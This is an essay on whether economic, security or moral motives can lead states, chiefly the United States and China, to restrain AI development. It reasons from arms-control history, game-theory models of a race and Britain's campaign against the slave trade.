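# Economic and Moral Motives for International Restraint on AI Development

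## What counts as an economic, a security or a moral reason for restraint?

International restraint on artificial intelligence (AI) means that states decide to build, train or deploy less of it than they could, alone or by agreement. Most of what scholars know about restraint between rivals comes from arms control, in which potential enemies cooperate to limit the development, number or use of weapons. That record is an imperfect guide to AI. Civilian engineers develop most of the technology, and Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, liken it to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a single weapon. A broad limit on AI could therefore reduce a state's income as well as its military strength.

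Much of the debate concerns systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many researchers now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived. Others doubt that it would change the world quickly, since even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

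### What a limit on AI could cover

Arms control can apply at any stage of a weapon's life. Lamberth and Scharre distinguish treaties that block access to a technology (the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty), treaties that ban making or stockpiling a weapon (anti-personnel landmines), treaties that cap the number of weapons (New START, between the United States and Russia) and rules on use in war.

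Proposals for AI fall along the same line. A pause stops development for a time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its statement of October 2025 asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The prohibition has no end date, and its conditions might never be met. A cap on training would limit the computing power that a developer may use to build one system, and work below the limit would go on. Limits on military use forbid particular applications, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, but don't restrict development. Some writers want an international agency to regulate superintelligence, or a single international project with a monopoly on advanced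 research, along the lines of the 1946 plans for atomic energy.

These limits differ greatly in their economic cost. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches does not reduce a software company's sales, while a tight cap on training would restrict both civilian and military work. Export controls on chips are different because they restrain a rival rather than the state that imposes them.

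The United States and China matter most because they lead the field. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the contest as one between two states because computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, so neither could force the other to stop without terrible risk. An agreement is also easier to reach with so few parties, as the Cold War treaties showed when two governments could settle most of the matter between them. That advantage may not last. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and they expect better algorithms to make ASI possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

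### The three motives

An economic motive is a reason for restraint based on money or output, most simply a wish to save the cost of a race. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of March 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Its author reasoned that if both empires built, the two lines would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. He still favoured building, because a Russian line without a British one would be much worse. Jervis points out that he never considered the case in which neither side built. The naval powers did consider that kind of bargain in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and a wish to avoid a costly naval race was a primary motive for the signatories, according to *Artificial Intelligence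 and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

A state may also hold back in return for a side payment, which can be money, trade or access to technology. An offer of advanced chips in exchange for a cap on training would count. Or the state may expect further AI development to damage its own economy, for instance through lost wages or through systems that firms cannot control well enough to sell. In that case the state no longer expects further development to benefit it economically, whereas a state that accepts a side payment may still think AI highly profitable but value the offer more.

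A security motive rests on a state's survival, its safety from attack or its standing against rivals. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in an AI race, all of which are security concerns. A rival might overtake the state that started the race. The race might set off a war, since fear of a sudden shift in power makes governments quick to use force in a crisis. And humans might lose control of an AI system, meaning that it acts outside human direction and they have no clear way to regain control. Economic and security motives overlap because income pays for armies, so a reason is best classified by what it ultimately rests on. A government that wants growth in order to afford more weapons has a security motive.

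A moral motive rests on what a state owes to others, and it would hold even if restraint left the state worse off. Writers on arms control do not always separate moral motives from security ones. Lamberth and Scharre explain the appeal of a ban by weighing a weapon's military value against its perceived "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries and indiscriminate killing but also threats to strategic stability and the political order. This broad category may be good enough to predict which weapons states will try to ban, but it does not show why they try. A state might support one ban to spare enemy soldiers needless pain, which is a moral motive, and another because the weapon gives both sides an incentive to strike first, which is a security motive.

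### Where fear of extinction belongs

Warnings about ASI often sound moral because they concern all of humankind, but a threat to humankind is also a threat to national survival, since no state can outlive humanity. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) take this point from the scholar Nathan Sears and argue from it that two governments that care only about their own survival could both prefer that nobody develop ASI. Restraint for that reason is self-interested but not for profit, so it counts as a security motive.

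Self-interest of this kind can also favour racing. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government on the verge of building ASI that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If the government holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI, after which either China loses control or the United States is at China's mercy. A government that rates loss of control and being at China's mercy as equally bad will build ASI because 10 per cent is less than 20, even though doing so risks everyone's lives.

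The result depends on treating extinction and defeat as equally bad. If the whole 20 per cent represented a Chinese victory with the system under control, a government that thought extinction more than twice as bad as defeat would hold back on these numbers alone. Concern for the rest of the world could easily push the ratio above two, but so could ordinary patriotism, since a nation can recover from defeat but not from extinction. A government's belief that extinction is much worse than defeat is therefore weak evidence that its motives are moral.

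The physicist Arthur Compton took an openly moral position during the Second World War, when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might vaporise the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. A state that reasons like Compton accepts its own defeat for the sake of others. A state makes a smaller sacrifice of the same kind when it gives up an advantage to protect foreigners or people not yet born, who can neither vote for its leaders nor threaten them.

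### Why motives are hard to read

Rulers have good reason to present self-interest as moral principle. Lamberth and Scharre list the papal bans on the crossbow among attempts by political leaders to suppress weapons that threatened their power. Germany seems to have been protecting its own soldiers when it withdrew a bayonet with a saw-toothed back edge in the First World War. The bayonet reportedly caused grievous wounds, but according to CNAS, Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German they caught with one.

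States often have several motives for restraint at once. Poison gas has some military value, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, yet most states have given it up. CNAS attributes this both to the suffering that gas causes and to fear of retaliation in kind. The treaty text does not show how much each motive mattered, and signatories may have had different reasons for signing.

States also contain groups with different interests. Roussel and colleagues concede that their model treats nations as rational actors, although a ruling party has elections to win and may prefer a short-term gain to the nation's long-term interest. The reasons people give for racing deserve as much suspicion as their reasons for stopping. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the American lobbying about a Chinese drive for ASI comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier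 cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat, though they accept that some of the lobbyists believe what they say.

### Three tests of a motive

Conduct is better evidence than speeches, and three questions help in reading it.

**Did the state give up something it wanted?** A government that renounces something it never wanted shows very little. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, quotes Ted Greenwood's 1986 judgement that no arms agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States both wanted and could have achieved while the agreement ran. Greenwood was writing about new technology, so treaties that cut the number of existing weapons could still pass this test. The ban on lasers designed to blind permanently required little sacrifice, because armies may keep lasers that dazzle temporarily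 and do much the same job. What a state gives up also helps to identify its motive. A state that gives up income to be safer did not act for money. If it gives up both income and safety, the most likely motive is moral, unless its leaders misjudged what they would lose.

One test of the motive for restraint is whether the restraint ended when the interest behind it changed. Britain and Germany both entered the Second World War hoping to spare cities from bombing. Lamberth and Scharre argue that Hitler held back because he feared retaliation. In August 1940 German aircraft strayed off course and bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin, and the Blitz followed. Once retaliation had come anyway, fear of it was no longer a reason for restraint. The pattern seems to be general. James Morrow studied breaches of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that a violation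 by one side almost always led to violations by the other, although democracies were somewhat slower to abandon their commitments. If restraint collapses when the interest changes, the interest mattered. Restraint that survives is harder to interpret, because habit or domestic law may have sustained it, or the interest may never have changed.

**Did the states with the most to lose join?** A country without a weapon can renounce it on principle without giving anything up. Rebecca Crootof, whose study of weapons bans CNAS draws on, argues that a ban is hard to call successful if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not. By that standard, a treaty against ASI with a hundred members, but without the United States and China, would be good evidence of world opinion but almost no evidence of what can persuade a leading power to accept restraint.

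### Two ways to want the same agreement and miss it

A state may sincerely want joint restraint and still not get it. Two simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, explain why. In the tables below, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 is its worst. The first number in each pair belongs to the United States and the second to China.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), each does better by confessing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent. With racing in place of confessing, it looks like this:

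| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better in either case, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2 when they could both have had 3 by holding back. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

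In a trust dilemma each side likes joint restraint best:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now the United States does best to hold back if China does, and to race if China races. Mutual restraint is the good equilibrium and a race is the bad one. Jervis uses Rousseau's story of a stag hunt, in which the hunters eat well if they all keep their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. A hunter who prefers stag may still run because he doubts that the others understand the situation or can control themselves, and voicing this doubt makes the others more likely to run. States must also worry that no government can bind its successors. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited is the main obstacle to cooperation, since a starving man will take the rabbit even among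 friends.

The two tables differ only in whether a state would rather race alone or have both states hold back. One technology can fit both tables, and a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives nuclear weapons as the example. Suppose a bomb costs 1 to build and lets its owner take 2 from an unarmed rival. A state that builds alone gains 1, while two states that both build lose 1 each, so each is better off building regardless of what the other does. But if the victim of an attack can always strike back, attacking first is worse than peace, and each side would fire its bomb only if it expected an attack.

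The numbers in the tables do not show what kind of motive produced them. Two governments that each believe their own victory would be best for humanity can face a prisoner's dilemma, just as two selfish ones can. The expense of racing, the danger of losing control or a moral objection to domination could each make it less attractive to race while the other side holds back. If any of these reasons is strong enough, the prisoner's dilemma in the first table becomes the trust dilemma in the second. Formal models of an AI race differ on which table applies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma because it assumes that states value being ahead over being safe, while Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of ASI make the race a trust dilemma.

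Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. In a trust dilemma, it lets a state see that its rival is holding back and gives it warning of a breakout, a secret or sudden return to forbidden development. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, verification cannot secure restraint by itself, because each side would race even if it were certain that the other had stopped.

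## Have rivals limited weapons because arms races cost too much?

Governments complain about the cost of arms races far more often than they agree to end one. The wish to save money mattered most in 1922, when the naval powers stopped building battleships. It failed to end the arms race in 1899, and scholars still disagree about how much it influenced the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

### Russia's field guns and the Hague Conference of 1899

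In February 1898 the Russian war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, briefed Tsar Nicholas II on the new field guns of France and Germany. The French gun was more alarming because a brake absorbed its recoil and returned the barrel to its place, so the crew did not have to aim again after every shot. Even the early prototypes could fire some twenty rounds a minute, while Russia's guns fired one. Stevenson (2018), in *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914*, gives Kuropatkin's estimate that quick-firing guns would cost Russia 130 million roubles. At the exchange rate of the time, that was nearly half of the army's annual budget. Russia was already spending heavily on its navy and on a build-up in East Asia, and it was finding it harder to borrow.

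Kuropatkin proposed a bargain with Austria-Hungary, a rival that faced a bill of about 100 million roubles for the same guns. For ten years neither empire would renew its artillery, and both would ban field guns that fired more than three rounds a minute. His motive was plainly economic, since both empires would save money without changing the balance between their armies.

The plan changed once it reached the foreign minister, Mikhail Muraviev. He saw that if only Russia and Austria stopped, they would fall behind everyone else, and he expected Germany to prevent its Austrian ally from agreeing. He thought it almost impossible to stop an invention from spreading. Limits on soldiers and budgets would be easier to monitor, and they would suit Russia, which had the largest standing army in Europe. His ministry also hoped that a reputation for peace would help Russia expand in East Asia.

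Muraviev mentioned none of this in August 1898, when he invited the powers to a conference. In his circular, reprinted in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*, he wrote of universal peace and the Tsar's "magnanimous and humanitarian views". He did mention money, but as a burden on all nations. He warned that governments were spending millions on weapons that a single new discovery could make worthless. Much the same thing had just happened to Russia's artillery.

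The humanitarian language may have been partly sincere. Tsar Nicholas had been reading Ivan Bloch, whom he also met. Bloch's six-volume study argued that a modern war would be long, unwinnable and ruinous. But Nicholas also accepted his family's advice that Russia must not appear unable to keep up in an arms race. His wish for peace did not make him willing to fall behind, so it fails the first test of a moral motive, which is whether the state gave up something it wanted.

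Russia proposed at The Hague in June 1899 that no state increase its peacetime army or military budget for five years, or its naval budget for three. Frederick Holls, a member of the American delegation, recorded the debate in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*. Colonel Gilinsky, the Russian delegate, said that the plan had humanitarian and economic purposes and that Russia had no selfish interest in it. Four days later he asked to exempt Russian troops in Central Asia and the Amur region on the Chinese border, arguing that they resembled other countries' colonial forces.

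The German delegate, General von Schwarzhoff, denied that the German people were collapsing under their taxes and said that both public and private wealth grew every year. His technical objection was harder to answer. An army's strength depends not only on its numbers but also on its railways, fortresses, training and reserves, so a state could respect the freeze and still become much stronger. German law also already required the army to grow until 1902 or 1903. The Spectator, a British weekly, reported that the delegates sat thunderstruck and that the project was understood to be dead. A subcommittee of military experts then examined the proposal for armies, and every member except Gilinsky thought it would be very difficult to carry out.

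Germany took the blame, but Stevenson finds that the Austro-Hungarian, British, American and French delegations privately shared its view. France had the best gun in Europe, and its leaders feared having to give it up so that Russia could save money. Hucker (2015), in *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy*, shows from the delegates' instructions that the British War Office warned the talks might be a trick to weaken the Royal Navy until a coalition could challenge it. Kaiser Wilhelm II believed that Russia wanted a freeze because it could not afford to keep up. He was largely right, and this points to a general weakness of the economic motive. A state that asks for a halt because it is running out of money gives its richer rivals a reason to continue.

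By the time the conference met, Russia itself had decided to buy quick-firing guns, partly because its War Ministry wrongly believed that Germany already had them. Germany had committed 140 million marks to a gun that the French model immediately outclassed, then spent some 300 million more replacing it. Britain spent over £4 million. France gained about a decade of superiority over Germany, but most of the other powers spent their money to avoid inferiority. Kuropatkin had been right about the waste, but no general wanted to use guns that fired one round a minute against guns that fired twenty.

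### Battleships and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

A second Hague conference in 1907 also failed to limit armaments, as did talks between Britain and Germany about their navies before 1914. The naval powers had more success for a while after the First World War. The United States, Britain and Japan were each planning large new fleets. In November 1921, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap 66 of them, finished or unfinished, totaling nearly 1.9 million tons. The plan was more specific than the other delegations had expected. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes the proposal as very welcome in a world tired of war and in a sharp economic downturn.

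Each signatory had its own money troubles. Britain's national debt had grown more than tenfold during the war. Gamble's (1993) dissertation, *Decline of the Dreadnought*, notes that scholars stress economic weakness when they explain why Britain accepted a limit on capital ships. The foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, feared that Britain would have to join a global arms race if the conference failed, according to a telegram cited in Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*. France had to rebuild its devastated north, and it gave its army priority over its navy. Italy was poorer still, and the treaty offered it equality with France without the expense of building up to the French level.

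Japan felt the strain most. The navy took about a third of the national budget in 1921, and the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, opposed the increases that the armed services wanted. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and Japan's chief delegate, explained his reasoning to his ministry that December. He wrote that Japan could not fight the United States without money, and that only the United States could lend it enough.

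The Americans, by contrast, could have outbuilt everyone. But Congress was reluctant to pay for a huge fleet in peacetime, and Senator William Borah had been pressing since December 1920 for an agreement among the three powers to halve naval construction. The American economic motive was voters' dislike of taxes rather than a danger of bankruptcy.

The treaty fixed the total size of each battle fleet:

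| State | Capital-ship tonnage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

With a few exceptions, the signatories also agreed not to build capital ships for ten years. Any replacement after that could displace no more than 35,000 tons. They separately capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers.

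Cost explains why the governments wanted a limit, but they also had to believe that they would be safe under it. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), an American paper written in the months after the conference and reproduced by Teaching American History, lists the aims in order: first better policies in the Far East, then a lower expectation of war in the Pacific, and only then a general limit on armaments. Other agreements at the conference dealt with China and the Pacific islands, and the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. Without bases nearby, the larger American fleet would have struggled to fight in Japanese waters. Katō could therefore accept three ships to America's five and still think Japan secure at home.

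Battleships also suited this kind of bargain. They were enormously expensive and impossible to hide in a shipyard, and an additional one gave little advantage if the rival built one too. Cruisers were cheaper, and they were useful for protecting trade and patrolling an empire. At Washington the powers limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number, and navies soon began building them to the maximum size. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to cap them and failed, mainly because Britain wanted many small cruisers for its sea routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. Hall (1982), an Oxford thesis on the naval treaties, calls the aftermath the low point of Anglo-American relations. The two countries settled the dispute in London in 1930, where Japan also accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

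The system lasted only a few more years. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and walked out of a new naval conference in January 1936. The limits expired at the end of that year.

Japan was still not rich enough to win a naval race, but different people now decided whether the price was too high. Takahashi, who was finance minister again in the 1930s, resisted the navy's demands as he had in 1921. He told a newspaper that he would go on resisting them even if Japan refused to be bound by any treaty. Rebellious soldiers murdered him in February 1936, as The National Interest recounts. His case shows that the cost of weapons is only a limited help to diplomacy. A finance minister who thinks a fleet unaffordable has a reason to build fewer ships with or without a treaty, and the expense won't much deter an officer who thinks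 empire is worth any price.

### Did economic strain make Gorbachev disarm?

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. In December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers.

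The Soviet economy was in trouble throughout these years, but nobody knows exactly how much of it the armed forces consumed. Until 1989 the official defence budget was around 20 billion roubles, which few people believed. That May Gorbachev announced a total of 77.3 billion, or roughly 9 per cent of national output. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the share at 15 to 17 per cent for the mid-1980s, and Gorbachev later wrote in his memoirs that it had been 20 per cent. Estimates vary because the state kept its accounts secret and planners rather than markets set the prices of weapons. The United States was spending about 6 per cent at the time, so the Soviet share was higher even by the lowest estimate.

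Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth's *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000/01) argues that economic strain helped end the Cold War. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s while the country paid for a military contest with a much richer alliance and for subsidies to its own allies. Isolation was also becoming more expensive because Western and Japanese firms increasingly shared research and production across borders, and Soviet industry could not join them while the Cold War lasted.

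Their best evidence is that many senior officers and conservative party officials accepted that the country had to cut its commitments, even though they disliked much of Gorbachev's new thinking about foreign policy. If both reformers and conservatives reached that conclusion, the state of the economy is a more likely cause than the reformers' ideas. Gorbachev also made the economic argument in private. In October 1986, just before he met Reagan at Reykjavik, he told colleagues that a new round of the arms race would be beyond Soviet strength and that the Soviet Union would lose it, according to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev. He had little reason to invent an economic excuse when speaking to them.

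In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista gives more credit to scientists. Soviet and Western physicists had met for decades at the Pugwash conferences and in similar groups, and under Gorbachev the Soviet physicists had access to the leadership. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and kept the moratorium until February 1987, although the United States went on testing. In July 1986, American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site to show that outsiders could monitor a ban. Scientists also argued that the Soviet Union didn't need to copy Reagan's planned missile shield because it could defeat the shield with cheap countermeasures. That advice helped Gorbachev in February 1987, when he stopped insisting on limits to the shield as a condition for the INF Treaty.

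In *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000), Robert English uses memoirs and interviews to trace the new thinking to intellectuals who had begun to question Soviet isolation during the thaw of the 1950s and 1960s, long before the economy reached a crisis. In a 2002 reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, he argued that decline left several options open, including a harsher dictatorship at home and a more hostile policy abroad. The Politburo had other candidates for leader in 1985, and some of them might well have chosen that path.

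The dates give English some support. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, when the economy had already been slowing for years. Four years later a new leader, Gorbachev, agreed to abolish the missiles. The INF Treaty didn't save much money, because the Soviet Union had already paid for most of the weapons it destroyed. American intelligence estimated that Soviet military spending kept rising in Gorbachev's first years and fell only from 1989. Brooks and Wohlforth can answer that the treaty was meant to end the confrontation that made the spending necessary, and that leaders need time to learn how bad a decline is and to try easier remedies first.

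The two explanations fit different decisions. Economic strain best explains Gorbachev's December 1988 announcement that he would cut the armed forces by half a million men, since soldiers cost money every year and the economy was by then visibly deteriorating. It is a much weaker explanation for the test moratorium, which saved little, and for the decision to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. The evidence about scientists and ideas is stronger for those decisions. Some of the ideas were about security rather than morality, including the belief that security could only be mutual, though Gorbachev often expressed it in the language of common humanity.

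### What happened when New START ran out

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty in this line. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It got through the American Senate because the Obama administration committed to spend more on the remaining weapons, not because the treaty would save money. A group of senators led by Jon Kyl demanded a long-term plan and budget for modernising the nuclear arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, and the administration responded with revised spending estimates.

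New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for one more year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On the day the treaty expired, he called it badly negotiated, accused Russia of violating it and asked for a better one. The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* reported that the White House press secretary knew of no temporary agreement to keep the limits.

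Reports from that month differ on what came next. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations and, for the first time in decades, no binding limit on either arsenal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cited reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking, but said both seemed poised to deploy more weapons. Trump wanted a deal that included China. China urged Washington to respond positively to the Russian offer, according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, but refused to negotiate about its own forces. Its reason, according to The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026), was that it has only a fraction of the American and Russian numbers.

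High costs were not enough to preserve New START's limits on American and Russian nuclear forces. In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over the ten years to 2034, and Russia was fighting an expensive war in Ukraine. Keeping the limits for another year would have cost neither government anything. Security concerns divided them, specifically mistrust over compliance and the growth of China's arsenal.

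The lapse is an imperfect test because a treaty can end without a build-up. If both countries stay near 1,550 warheads because they cannot afford more missiles, cost will still be restraining them, just as Takahashi would have restrained the Japanese navy without a treaty. But a tight budget would do little to stop them from first loading the spare warheads they keep in storage onto existing missiles, which costs far less than building new missiles.

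### Why cost pressure may fail for a technology that pays

Cost pressure was most effective at limiting battleships, which were expensive and gave little advantage once a rival had them too. Quick-firing guns were also expensive, but the powers bought them because an army without them risked defeat. This fits CNAS's finding from the wider record that a weapon's military value is the most important influence on whether states want to control it.

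AI has a larger civilian market than battleships or field guns had. Suppose two rivals each consider spending 10 on a weapon with no civilian use. If both build it, their efforts cancel out and each has lost 10, so an agreement not to build it would save each of them 10. Now suppose the same 10 buys a technology that also earns 14 in civilian income, whatever the rival does. If both develop it, their military efforts still cancel out, but each ends up 4 ahead, so an agreement to stop would cost each of them 4. The economic motive then favors development, and only a security or moral motive strong enough to outweigh the lost income could justify a halt.

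In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) supposes that the signatories would hold back even though they expected unrestricted development to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth, because they feared AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He also expects companies with a stake in AI to work hard to meet any conditions for relaxing the limits, regardless of what those conditions were for.

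A government's interest in limiting weapons also depends on who pays for them. Kuropatkin and Takahashi had to fund guns and ships from state budgets that also covered everything else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are driving AI. When investors bear most of the cost, a finance minister has less reason to ask for a truce and may want the tax revenue that AI could bring.

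A shortage of money can still slow an AI race without any agreement. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that the only constraints on the race are now financial and physical, including the capacity of capital markets to fund up to $9 trillion of investment over five years. If investors refused to provide that money, development would slow. But they would be refusing because they expected poor profits, and nothing would commit them to holding back once their expectations improved.

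An economic motive could still support a ceiling on AI, even where it works against a complete halt. In the example above, suppose that after the first profitable 10, each rival spends another 10 that earns only 3, and does so only for fear of falling behind. Each would be 7 better off if both skipped the second round. They could agree to skip it for the same reason the naval powers gave up battleships, and each rival would keep the profitable part of the technology. The scope for such a bargain depends on how much AI spending would be worthwhile without a rival.

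## Have moral arguments made states give up something useful to them?

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best evidence that a moral motive can outweigh a loss of income. The campaign began when Britain banned its own trade in 1807 and ended when Cuba stopped importing slaves in 1867. Bans on weapons are weaker evidence, because fear of retaliation often gives armies a reason to hold back even without moral objections.

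### What Britain gave up to end the slave trade

Britain was a leading power, and its campaign against the slave trade cost it income for sixty years while its competitors carried on trading. The case differs from arms control because the slave trade was a business rather than a weapon, and Britain gave it up without waiting for its rivals to agree.

British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and in 1805–06 British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. They added the government's expenses to the losses of traders and consumers:

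| Source of loss | Per cent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24 |

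These items add up to 1.95 rather than 1.78. The difference equals the figure for West African exports, so Kaufmann and Pape may have already counted those exports under the slave trade.

Most of the total is lost business, so the estimate depends on how much trade Britain would have kept without abolition, which nobody can observe. But even half of 1.78 per cent would be a lot for a state to give up for foreigners. Norway, the most generous aid donor between 1975 and 1996, gave about 0.81 per cent of its national product in aid that recipients did not have to spend on Norwegian goods.

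About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly of disease off West Africa. It led to a war scare with the United States in 1841, a long quarrel with France over the right to search ships and a short undeclared war with Brazil in 1850. At its peak around 1850, more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy was on anti-slavery patrol, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarises new archival work by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but they reduced the trade only modestly. The trade fell much further after 1850, when Brazil began to enforce its own ban under British pressure.

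Many Britons knew that ending the slave trade and slavery would cost them money. In 1789, for example, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned Parliament to end the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833, Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners, a sum that shocked taxpayers already carrying a huge national debt. From 1835 to 1846, consumers paid at least £5 million a year extra for sugar because customs duties kept out cheaper sugar grown by slaves abroad.

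### Did abolition really cost Britain anything?

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the West Indian colonies were already in decline and that abolition served British capitalism. If he was right, Britain gave up a failing business, and the moral language made an economic decision look better than it was.

Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807 and that public pressure forced Parliament to act against the country's economic interest. Most specialists now side with Drescher, but the economic historian Barbara Solow defended Williams in an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books in January 2012. She cited newer research by David Beck Ryden, who found London warehouses full of sugar that nobody would buy and West Indian planters begging Parliament for help. David Brion Davis,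 a historian of slavery, answered that the war with Napoleon had disrupted exports, so a glut in London did not prove that the colonies were in lasting decline. In 1806–07 Britain delivered a larger share of the Atlantic market's sugar and coffee than ever before. Davis added that Ryden confined the decline to a few years after 1799 and did not think slave labour inefficient.

Later events also count against Williams. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in competing slave economies. Planters abroad would hardly have expanded so much if slavery had become unprofitable. The sugar glut may have made abolition easier to pass in 1807, but it cannot explain why Britain kept paying for abolition for another sixty years.

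Economic change may still have mattered by shifting who held power. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, argue that industrialisation gave more power to groups that had different values and little money at stake in slavery. On their account, moral argument became effective partly because the people it persuaded were gaining influence.

### How a minority committed the state

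Most of the abolitionists' core supporters were Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists). They were never close to a majority. Kaufmann and Pape therefore ask why Dissenters would accept such high costs, and why politicians who did not share their zeal went along with them.

Many Dissenters saw slavery as part of a wider corruption that also included aristocratic rule and an established Church that kept them out of universities and public offices. West Indian planters also harassed Dissenting missionaries. Many abolitionists believed that God would punish England for slavery. James Stephen, one of their leading writers, asked in 1807 why the country faced war and possible revolution, and told his readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the cause of God's anger. This fear resembles a security motive because it concerns the nation's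 survival, but abolitionists expected punishment only because they already thought slavery a terrible wrong.

Kaufmann and Pape doubt that concern for distant strangers would have been enough without this wish to reform England. Most Britons had considered slavery immoral long before the 1780s, but almost nobody had tried to stop it.

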